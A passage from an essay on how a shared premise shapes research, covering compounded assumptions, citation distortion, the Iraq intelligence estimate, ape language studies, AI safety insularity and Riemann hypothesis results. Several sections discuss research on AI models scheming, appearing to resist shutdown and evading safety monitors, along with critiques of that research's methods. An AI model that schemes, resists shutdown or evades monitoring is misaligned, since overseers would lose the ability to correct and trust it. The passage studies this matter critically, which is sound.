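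He also thought these planners would miss their real opportunities. He expected that if people survived, it would be through good luck that nobody had predicted, and that only those who had kept working on the actual problem would be able to use it. Luck of some kind is much more likely than the particular luck a plan requires. And because people can answer any objection with "we are doomed otherwise", they can use it to defend harmful plans as well as merely hopeless ones.

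Mara's monitor will do what she hopes only if five assumptions hold: AGI arrives within three years, the first AGIs resemble today's models, companies install the monitor, their staff act on its warnings, and the AIs do not learn to evade it. If each has a 70% chance of holding, which might seem fairly safe, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

She can still reasonably build it, but at 17%, the leverage rule requires nearly five times the leverage of the alternative. By the time she considers whether staff will act on warnings, she has already accepted three assumptions and may treat the probability as 70%, at which less than half the leverage of the alternative would be enough.

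Multiplying 70% by itself can also mislead, because the assumptions may depend on each other. Each assumption's probability should be estimated given that the earlier ones hold, as in Taylor and MacAskill's estimate of the future's value. If AGI comes within three years, engineers have less time to change their designs, so the first AGIs are more likely to resemble today's models. But companies racing to build AGI that quickly may be less willing to stop work when a monitor raises an alarm.

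| How the five assumptions are related | Probability of each, given the earlier ones | All five hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 17% |
| Each makes the later ones likelier | 70%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 46% |
| Early AGI helps the second and hurts the fourth | 70%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 70% | 15% |

Someone who replies to Yudkowsky that the stages are not independent must therefore also show that the assumptions support each other, as in the second row. A better reply is that the product of the probabilities gives the chance of only one route to success. A company that never installs Mara's monitor, for example, may have built a good one of its own.

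### Nine wrong guesses at a puzzle

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raymond Arnold, who designs planning exercises, describes people making convenient assumptions aloud. He gave three junior alignment researchers, one at a time, a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn a level's rules by moving things around, but Arnold asked the researchers to write down a complete plan first and to say how likely each step was to work.

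Three people each studied the level and concluded that it was impossible unless a certain assumption was true. They said they did not really believe the assumption, but then put its probability at about 70%. When the plan based on it failed, they picked a different doubtful assumption and gave that one about 70% too. One of them lowered his estimate to 60% on his second or third attempt. All nine of their predictions were wrong.

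Nine failures would have had a probability of about one in 38,000 if the predictions had been well calibrated and independent, but three guesses by one person stuck on one level are far from independent. Counting each person once, the probability is 0.3³, or about 3%, which is suggestive for an informal exercise with three people and no comparison group. A later group, with more experienced people and several pessimists, did better overall. One member solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given an appropriately low estimate.

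Arnold points out that puzzles differ from research because someone designed them to be both solvable and counterintuitive. Because a puzzle is solvable, the researchers' reasoning is better than it sounds. If a level really would be impossible unless an assumption were true, the assumption must be true. Their mistake was to think they had considered every possibility. People who reason the same way about AI can make that mistake too, and they also have no guarantee that a solution exists.

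### Playing to your outs

Yudkowsky advised people to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving humanity's odds of survival even when these are tiny. Jeffrey Ladish accepted the aim but found the slogan depressing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he proposed a replacement from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and plays to be ready if one comes up, however unlikely that is.

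This seems to recommend what Yudkowsky warned against. Ladish answered by distinguishing comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time. Someone who does this doesn't need to think the plan will succeed.

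Several commenters replied that card players know what is in their deck, whereas people trying to survive AI do not know their outs. One worried about drastic plans that look rational only if there is no other way to avoid disaster. People can act on that assumption without stating it if they forget to ask whether somebody else might have a better idea. Ladish agreed that finding outs is hard and said he knew of none, though he was working on things that outs might require.

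His distinction is useful to Mara if she applies it to each assumption separately. Most ways of keeping control of AI probably require people to notice when an AI is sabotaging their work, so she can treat that assumption as necessary. None of them requires AGI to arrive within three years. Her project depends on that assumption, but humanity would probably be safer if it were false.

### How citation turned a hypothesis into a fact

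A premise can also come to seem more certain as one author after another repeats it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced this process for the claim that, in a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis, muscle fibres produce the protein beta-amyloid and are injured by it. Beta-amyloid is best known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, where its role is a separate dispute. Greenberg collected every statement of the claim in the English-language papers indexed by PubMed, the US government's database of medical research, up to October 2007. He found 242 papers linked by 675 citations, and sorted the citations by whether they supported the claim.

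Only ten of the papers that Greenberg compared had tested the assumption. Four reported supporting data, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the assumption. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more, from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, reported related molecules in regenerating muscle in all the other muscle diseases it had examined.

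Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Authors left out the critical data, though nobody had published a rebuttal of it. Greenberg called this *citation bias*.

They also cited review articles as support, which he called *amplification* because a review adds no data. He counted 220,553 supporting citation paths, meaning chains of citations from one paper to another, and 63% of them ran through a single review. Paths multiply much faster than citations, so the total is less surprising than it sounds. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations make 40 paths from a paper to an experiment. Even so, a reader who checked the references in most of these papers would have found what looked like broad agreement but came largely from one research group.

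Greenberg's third main category was *invention*, for claims that citation alone had created or strengthened. It has several forms.

| Distortion | What authors did |
|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning. Three papers reported that a study had confirmed the claim, though three of its five patients had none of the protein and the other two had it in only a few fibres. |
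| Citation transmutation | Cited a hypothesis as a fact. |
| Dead end citation | Cited papers that do not address the claim at all. |
| Back door invention | Cited short conference abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers. |
| Title invention | Announced an experimental result in the title of a paper that reports no such experiment. |

Transmutation is the most relevant to a conditional programme. One of the original papers suggested that deposits of beta-amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Some version of this claim appeared in 27 papers as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and nine of the 37 citations they gave for it were to papers that didn't address it. Something similar happened in climate research when authors began to describe RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions,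 as business as usual.

Other researchers had meanwhile built on the claim by making cells and mice that overproduced the protein. Their experiments could show what happens to muscle if it contains too much beta-amyloid, but not whether patients' muscle does. Yet some of these papers were cited so often that Greenberg's analysis ranked them among the ten most authoritative sources for the claim. This is a particular danger for successful conditional programmes, because a large number of good papers on what follows from P can look like evidence for P even if none of them tested it.

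The claim also helped researchers win grants. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found citation bias or invention in eight. One proposal justified its focus on beta-amyloid by calling the protein's build-up an early event in the disease. As evidence, it cited one paper that had only proposed the idea and another that called it likely based on the first.

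None of this required anyone to lie. Many authors may never have heard of the critical papers, because the reviews they read did not mention them. Greenberg adds that scientists have little more to say about something they failed to find, so they rarely cite their own negative results. Funders also prefer a hypothesis with support in the literature, which gives applicants a reason to repeat the accepted view.

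Greenberg studied how people cited the claim and did no experiments on whether it was true. He also chose a single claim in his own specialty, so his study doesn't show how common such cases are. *Selective citation in scientific literature* (2019) reports a much milder bias in a different field: papers that found bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, harmful to human health were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that did not. An established claim may be harder to correct than these figures suggest. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (2019) lists ideas that have survived for decades despite fundamental flaws, such as the theory that each pupil has a learning style, and argues that authors' preference for positive citations works against critics of such ideas.

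The same thing could happen to a forecast. Mara might write that she assumes AGI by 2029, a colleague might cite her as expecting it, and a policy brief might cite them both as evidence that experts expect it. When Patel left out the condition in Kokotajlo's prediction of disaster, Kokotajlo was there to correct him, but authors seldom get that chance when other people cite their papers.

### Layers of judgment about Iraq

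Writers who keep some of their "probablys" can still mislead readers if each judgment rests on the one before. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes for policymakers, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had probably stocked at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents, possibly 500, much of it added in the past year. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no such stockpile.

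The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces the conclusion that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons and built up its stocks back to a tanker truck. Analysts thought the presence of a particular truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely for that reason, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, and they based their conclusion about production and stocks largely on that judgment.

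The committee called this *layering* and did not object to the practice itself. Analysts often have to connect fragments of information, and they can properly base one judgment on another if they carry the uncertainty from each into the next. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three steps from the truck to renewed production was 70% likely given the one before. The probability that all three held would be about 34%. As with Mara's forecast about monitors, this is a minimum for renewed production, because Iraq could have resumed production whatever the truck was doing. But a policymaker who saw only the last step would take the probability to be 70%.

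The estimate admitted that analysts had little specific information about the stockpile, but readers still could not tell how many uncertain judgments it was based on. Elsewhere the estimate dropped the uncertainty and stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". The committee thought Iraq's long record of deceiving inspectors could reasonably have led analysts to conclude that it *may* have kept such weapons, but the evidence did not justify stating that it had them.

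The judgment that Iraq's biological weapons programme was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War had a weakness similar to that of Greenberg's network. It depended mainly on reports of mobile laboratories, and most of those reports came from one source, code-named Curve Ball, whom US agencies had never been able to question directly.

Much of what the Senate Intelligence Committee found also fits Koehler's account of how people treat a hypothesis they have assumed. Officials instructed agents in the field to find out where Iraq was hiding its weapons, but never whether it had any. Analysts tended to assume that sources who denied the weapons programmes were lying or ignorant, and that sources who described them were well informed. When United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programmes, many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraq's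 skill at deception.

Iraq might have deceived the inspectors, so their failure to find weapons was only weak evidence against the premise that it had them. But it was still some evidence, because finding weapons would have strongly supported the premise. Similarly, Mara's imagined debate with Jonas could raise her probability for early AGI only because it could also have lowered that probability. If she takes every impressive new model as a sign that AGI is close, and every disappointing one as a sign that companies are holding back their best models, she is no longer testing her premise.

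## Does a shared premise close a field to outsiders?

If Mara has stopped testing her premise, someone who doesn't share it might notice before she does. Whether she hears from such people depends on her field's *insularity*, the tendency of its members to collaborate with, cite and review one another. Researchers who agree on a premise save time, as in Kuhn's account of normal science, but they also hear less criticism of it.

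### What insiders gain

Celia Ford interviewed AI safety researchers about this for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a new research team, told her that he has to vet a stranger from the internet but can just message someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. So many overworked peer reviewers in computer science have handed papers to ChatGPT that a major machine learning conference publicly condemned the practice.

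Mara's premise makes a three-month review look even longer, because it would take a twelfth of the time she thinks she has, but only a sixtieth of Jonas's fifteen years. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told Ford that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. People with short timelines therefore have a reason to skip the review in which somebody might question those timelines. The reason is weaker than it sounds, because Mara could post her paper online, submit it to a conference and keep working while the reviewers read it. She would lose only the weeks it takes to write the paper.

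David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tend to give three reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they don't know how to write papers for them, they are too busy, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." But those people may miss important mistakes. Researchers who study language processing also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore mainstream venues and then reinvent existing methods.

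Outsiders helped create this separation, because until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". People who couldn't get university jobs or funding had to find colleagues and money elsewhere, and most of the money came from donors who shared their worries. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups preparing for transformative AI. Many of the people it supports are also friends, housemates or partners, and they may hesitate to criticise each other's work. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so even Ford's criticism came from inside the network she was describing.

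### How separate is AI safety research?

We cannot tell from interviews how common any of this is. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the field's boundary with AI ethics. They define safety researchers as mostly concerned with controlling very capable systems, and ethics researchers as mostly concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and recorded who had written papers together. To keep the network manageable, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

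Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Their percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. With only two camps, about 51 of the 100 would have stayed within one camp even if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. The real figure is much higher, but people who study the same subject naturally write together. Roytburg and Miller do not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of neighbouring specialties, so their figure cannot show that AI safety is unusually insular.

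The two camps may also be less distinct than the figure suggests. Half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both, yet the percentages don't count collaborations with a mixed group separately. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these authors out of the calculation or to have assigned each to one camp.

They also write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results are for authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network however it is divided, so the 88.1% is weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

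The lengths of the chains are similarly ambiguous.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps | Within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the labels were shuffled, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would be within five steps of each other, so the camps are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance. But an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a typical safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

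Even the study's clear result, that people mostly write papers within their own camp, is only indirect evidence about criticism, because researchers can criticize the work of people they never write papers with. The study omits preprints and online forums, where alignment researchers publish much of their work and often argue about it. It also omits papers on other subjects, so a safety researcher who collaborates widely with the rest of machine learning would look as isolated as one who doesn't.

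The study also cannot show that a shared premise caused the split. Its safety camp includes people who study how to stop users from tricking chatbots, and some of them may expect AGI in fifty years or never. The two camps also have different training, methods and conferences. One of their disputes does concern the premise. Some ethics researchers argue that worrying about speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people AI is already harming. But co-authorship records cannot separate the effect of that dispute from the effect of going to different conferences.

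### The apes that seemed to talk

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses a historical case to argue that insularity can damage research. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, from the US space programme, raised her in a trailer almost as their own child, and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to express something new. Other researchers reported similar successes, and in 1978 Francine Patterson, who had taught a gorilla, Koko, declared that "language is no longer the exclusive domain of man".

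Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared the enthusiasm. He named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But Terrace also recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and he spent hours replaying the videos and counting signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs of repeated begging for an orange, with no grammar. The evidence was consistent with Nim having simply learned that making lots of signs brought food and tickling. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders withdrew from the field.

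Summerfield and colleagues blame several things besides wishful thinking. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes without counting the failures. If an ape produces thousands of sign combinations, a few will fit the occasion by luck, and nobody had worked out how many to expect. Researchers also hadn't specified in advance what would count as language, so they relied on recognising it when they saw it.

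They see the same faults in research on AI *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Many of the best-known claims, they argue, rest on striking examples, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attribute beliefs and desires to AI systems without establishing that they have them. They also object that the story used in a test can make a model's behavior seem threatening. A model given contradictory instructions about shutting itself down may waver between them, and observers may call this resisting shutdown. Nobody would worry if it wavered in the same way between recommending two desserts. Running both tests would show whether the wavering has anything to do with shutdown.

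As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discuss as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed. Most came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" who had argued that AGI and superintelligence might arrive soon. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that groupthink is a constant risk, but they do not show that it caused any particular mistake. Researchers who share no premise also leave out control conditions.

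Mara might object that if scheming could be catastrophic, perhaps researchers should count even weak evidence as a sign of it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that people who adjust their reading of the evidence to the size of the danger invite groupthink and confirmation bias. Under the leverage rule, a large danger increases the good that work on it would do if the danger were real, but it doesn't make the danger more likely to be real.

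They conceded that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, become more capable every few months. A study with every possible control might appear too late to matter, so an early, rough report is sometimes the better choice. But they thought that by 2025 the field had gone too far toward such reports.

The ape case is weak evidence for the value of outsiders, because Terrace was an insider who wanted the premise to be true. He found the problem because he kept complete records and counted. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are not hostile outsiders either. They write that they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

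### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on four of the papers they cite, replied publicly. He welcomed the criticism and agreed that the research needed more rigour. He also accepted some responsibility for the whole line of work, since he had helped start it.

He argued that how much a study needs controls depends on its purpose. They are essential for measuring how *likely* a model is to misbehave, because it is trivially easy to get a model to misbehave by telling it to. One clear example can show a lot about whether a model is *capable* of some sophisticated act, if nothing simpler could explain the example. Refuting a claim such as "this model always follows its rules" takes only one counterexample.

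Hubinger is right about the logic, but the ape research shows the risk in his second category. People took a single striking example, "water bird", as proof of a capability, though simpler explanations existed. Hubinger warned that researchers can easily fool themselves about how sophisticated a behaviour is. Counterexamples have a different weakness. One broken rule disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules, but it doesn't show how often the model breaks them in ordinary use, which is what most readers of a news story want to know.

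Hubinger flatly rejected the complaint about words such as "wants" and "pretends". Without them, he thought, the papers would be much harder to understand and no more scientific. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. Hubinger accepted the comparison but argued that the character does have desires, and that they matter a great deal because users mostly meet one character, the default assistant. Both sides could test whether the character behaves the same way when the story changes, which would be more useful than agreeing on a vocabulary.

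Hubinger also suggested that the early ape researchers may have been closer to the truth than their reputation implies. In February 2026, Ars Technica's *Watch Kanzi the bonobo pretend to have a tea party* reported a study in *Science* in which a bonobo took part in a make-believe tea party. The study is evidence of imagination, but it doesn't support the claims about grammar.

Researchers can agree with critics more easily than they can change their methods. Some of the changes that Summerfield and colleagues recommended had begun before they wrote. They noted that more papers were using control conditions and reporting statistics, that the field had high standards for releasing data and code, and that some researchers had preregistered parts of their analysis. Nine months later, *Scheming in the wild* (April 2026) still listed a lack of hypotheses among the limitations of scheming research,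 along with experiments that show what models can do when prompted rather than what they tend to do. It cites earlier work for both points, so it is weak evidence that nothing had changed in between. The paper looks for real-world incidents in an attempt to avoid contrived tests.

The exchange suggests that the field listens to critics who share its concern about AI but object to its methods. It isn't evidence of how the field would treat someone who thought the concern itself was misplaced.

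### Do close communities make more mistakes?

The ape language project is a single case, and people remember it because it ended badly. Biomedicine offers a much larger sample. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) examines 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. It compares them with results from a large programme in which robots tested thousands of drugs, independently of the published claims. A claim replicated if the robots' result pointed in the same direction. Since there are only two directions, about half of all claims would replicate by chance.

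The analysis of communities covered 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and on which the robots' results were consistent across conditions. A community counted as *centralised* if a few people had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, the same claim from the most centralised one would have a chance of about 52%.

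Papers that shared authors agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by unconnected teams. The extra agreement was apparently weak evidence, because a claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper, even when many papers supported it. The beta-amyloid claim that Greenberg traced fits this pattern, since all its supporting data came from one laboratory.

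Outsiders may also stay away from a topic once a close group has claimed it. Among 295 well-supported claims, those that overlapping authors had proposed and confirmed later had more centralised communities than those that independent authors had confirmed. Danchev and colleagues call this result exploratory, and another possible explanation is that some topics interest only a few people.

The study is observational, so something else about centralised communities might explain their poorer record. For instance, they tended to use similar methods and cite the same earlier papers, and a group that shares a method can repeat any error in it. But when Danchev and colleagues analysed these factors together, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the differences.

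They do not recommend breaking up every close team. People who have worked together before produce more than new partners do, and are more likely to win funding and finish their projects. But while close teams raise a field's output, they may also make its results less reliable. So a test of Mara's monitor by Jonas's group, using its own code and models, would be worth more than several confirmations by her colleagues.

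### Can researchers share too much?

Mara and her colleagues also read each other's results within days, which can have a drawback. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used a computer simulation to show that a group can sometimes reach the truth more reliably if its members know less about one another's results.

Suppose ten doctors have an old drug that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures 50.1%, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion about the new drug and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from, using Bayes's rule, which specifies how far evidence should shift a probability. The doctors repeat this many times. If they all come to prefer the old drug,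 nobody collects any more data on the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

The difference is so small that a batch of 1,000 patients will make the new drug look worse than the old one about 46% of the time. If all ten doctors see every result, one run of bad luck can put them all off the new drug at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, bad results spread slowly, so somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to show that it is better. The ring takes longer to reach agreement, so the group has to choose between speed and reliability.

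Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulation with many other numbers and found that the ring's advantage is usually tiny or absent. For ten doctors with batches of 1,000, it disappeared once the new drug cured 52.5% of patients, when a batch is misleading only about 5% of the time. The advantage also shrinks in larger groups, which collect more data. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, a fully connected group chose the right drug 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few people would accept for so small a gain in accuracy.

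Less communication among researchers helps noticeably only when the community is small, data come in small batches and the rival theories are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that sharing less data would be an odd response to a shortage of it. They would prefer to have some stubborn or curious people keep investigating the less promising theory, and to have standards for how much evidence a field needs before it drops one. Both measures would keep a theory under study long enough for a fair test while still letting everyone see all the results.

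Philosophers have usually illustrated Zollman's result with stomach ulcers. In a 1954 study, the prominent gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in 1,180 people and found none because his method was unsuitable for detecting them. On the usual account, so many doctors heard about his result that the whole field dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers and took three decades to recover.

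Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked how much research on bacterial causes there had been for Palmer to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, whereas 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Most researchers seem to have given up on bacteria before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and appeared to work. A wartime rise in ulcers among soldiers made stress seem a more plausible cause.

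Radomski and colleagues add that if Palmer's paper had been as widely read as people say, somebody should have noticed the flaw in his method, especially since an earlier paper he cited had warned about it. Communication spreads criticism as well as mistakes, and Zollman's model leaves this out. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of the effect Zollman describes, though their own search did not cover papers in other languages. Doctors did share a mistaken premise about ulcers for decades, but it may have lasted mainly because treatments based on it worked fairly well, which can happen even in a field completely open to outsiders.

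Zollman's model also fits some of Mara's choices better than others. In it, doctors stop learning about a new drug when they stop prescribing it. Evidence about when AGI will arrive will keep coming whatever Mara works on, because companies keep releasing models. But only people who work on Jonas's theoretical approach produce evidence about whether it can succeed. If everyone in the field dropped it after the same discouraging result, nobody would find out if that result was a fluke. Kitcher wanted a minority to work on the less likely theory in case it was true, and here the field also needs that minority's results to learn how likely the theory is. Jonas can be part of that minority and still read everything Mara publishes.

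## What happens to conditional results in mathematics and cryptography?

Mara and Jonas may wait years to learn who is right about AGI. Within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, mathematicians learned whether several of their own disputed premises were true. They practise logical conditioning and write each premise into the theorem that needs it, so they could work out which results the news affected.

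### The Riemann hypothesis and the count of primes

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. For large enough *s*, the function is the sum of 1/*n*ˢ over all positive whole numbers *n*, and mathematicians extend it to complex values of *s*. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, states the hypothesis as the claim that every zero whose real part lies between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½.

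The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are 25 primes up to 100, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is at most a constant times √*x* ln *x*. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out the constant in 1976. Writing π(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x*, he showed that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

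|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / 8π,

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is too high by 38,263, and Schoenfeld's bound allows an error of about 1.1 million.

The proof matters for numbers too large for anyone to check. It added nothing new about the primes up to a trillion, which people had already counted. A zero with real part θ causes an error of roughly *x* to the power θ in estimates of the number of primes up to *x*, and until 2026 nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) reports that, shortly before the full result, mathematicians proved that no zeros have real parts above ⅞. For *x* = 10²⁴, that limits the error to about 10²¹, ignoring smaller factors, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹².

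Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein describes his own checks, which confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

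Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, however long the proof is. This prevents the kind of error Greenberg found in muscle disease papers, where a later author stated a hypothesis as fact by leaving out the word "may". But Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so experts had to check that themselves.

Hardly anyone understands the proof yet. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it, but the guide still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. This lack of understanding has little effect on von Koch's theorem, which depends only on the hypothesis being true. It matters more to people who want to prove related hypotheses by the same method.

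### Which hypothesis did a theorem assume?

Many theorems need more than the Riemann hypothesis. The *generalised* Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are like the zeta function except that the *n*th term in the sum has a weight that depends on the remainder when *n* is divided by some fixed number. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example for division by 4, where remainder 1 gets a weight of +1, remainder 3 gets −1 and even numbers get 0. Mathematicians can use these functions to count the primes with each remainder separately.

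Alpöge's proof covers this hypothesis too, so it also removes the condition from theorems such as the one behind Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number is prime. The test tries a series of smaller numbers, any of which may show that the number is composite. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalised hypothesis is true, trying every number below 2(ln *n*)² is enough to test a number *n*. For a 100-digit number that means at most about 106,000 trials, and a number that passes them all is now certainly prime. But Miller's result had lost much of its practical value before the proof, because in 2002 computer scientists found an efficient test that needs no unproved hypothesis, and most software uses a quicker test with random trials.

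The proof does not cover the *extended* Riemann hypothesis, which concerns Dedekind zeta functions. Each of these functions belongs to a number field, a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions.

| Hypothesis | Functions it concerns | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann | the zeta function | proved |
| Generalised | Dirichlet L-functions | proved |
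| Extended | Dedekind zeta functions | proved for some number fields |

Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math posted *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), which settles the extended hypothesis for totally real and CM number fields. Axiom took three theorems from the literature without reproving them and named them in the abstract. It then used Lean to check that the main results follow from them, so anyone who doubts one of the three knows exactly what depends on it.

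Writers use the names of these hypotheses inconsistently. Cook reserves "extended" for Dedekind zeta functions, Naru News lists it as another name for the generalised hypothesis, and many number theorists use "generalised" for both. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved Artin's conjecture assuming a hypothesis of this kind. The conjecture predicts, for instance, that the powers of 2 give every nonzero remainder modulo p for infinitely many primes p. Hooley's argument needs the hypothesis for number fields that are neither totally real nor CM. A reader who saw only the label "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis" could wrongly conclude that Alpöge had completed Hooley's proof.

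Some theorems that assume the extended Riemann hypothesis may need only a weaker result. Thorner (2026) proved in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* that the Dedekind zeta function of every number field has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. Later versions and a further paper lowered this bound to 31/32 and then to about 0.875. Theorems that need only some strip without zeros therefore no longer depend on the extended hypothesis.

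### A theorem that is true either way

Number theorists once used the generalised Riemann hypothesis to prove an unconditional result without knowing whether the hypothesis was true. The result concerns numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−*d*. With *d* = 5, the number 6 factors as 2 × 3 and also as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. The *class number* of such a system measures how badly unique factorisation fails. It is 1 if every number factors in only one way, and 2 for *d* = 5. Gauss conjectured in 1801 that class numbers grow without limit as *d* increases.

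Gauss conjectured that the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields grow without limit. Erich Hecke proved this on the assumption that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and Edmund Landau published Hecke's argument in 1918. In 1933 Max Deuring showed that if the ordinary Riemann hypothesis is false, only finitely many of these fields have class number 1. A year later Hans Heilbronn showed that if the generalised hypothesis is false, class numbers grow without limit. Since the generalised hypothesis must be either true or false, Hecke's and Heilbronn's results together prove Gauss's conjecture.

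A false hypothesis helps because it provides a counterexample. If one L-function had a zero in the wrong place, that zero would restrict where the zeros of other L-functions can be, which would make nearly all the other class numbers larger.

If P is the generalised Riemann hypothesis and Q is Gauss's conjecture, Pr(Q | P) and Pr(Q | not P) are both 1, so Q is certain whatever the probability of P. Deuring and Heilbronn finished the proof by studying the case in which P is false, which people in conditional programmes tend to neglect.

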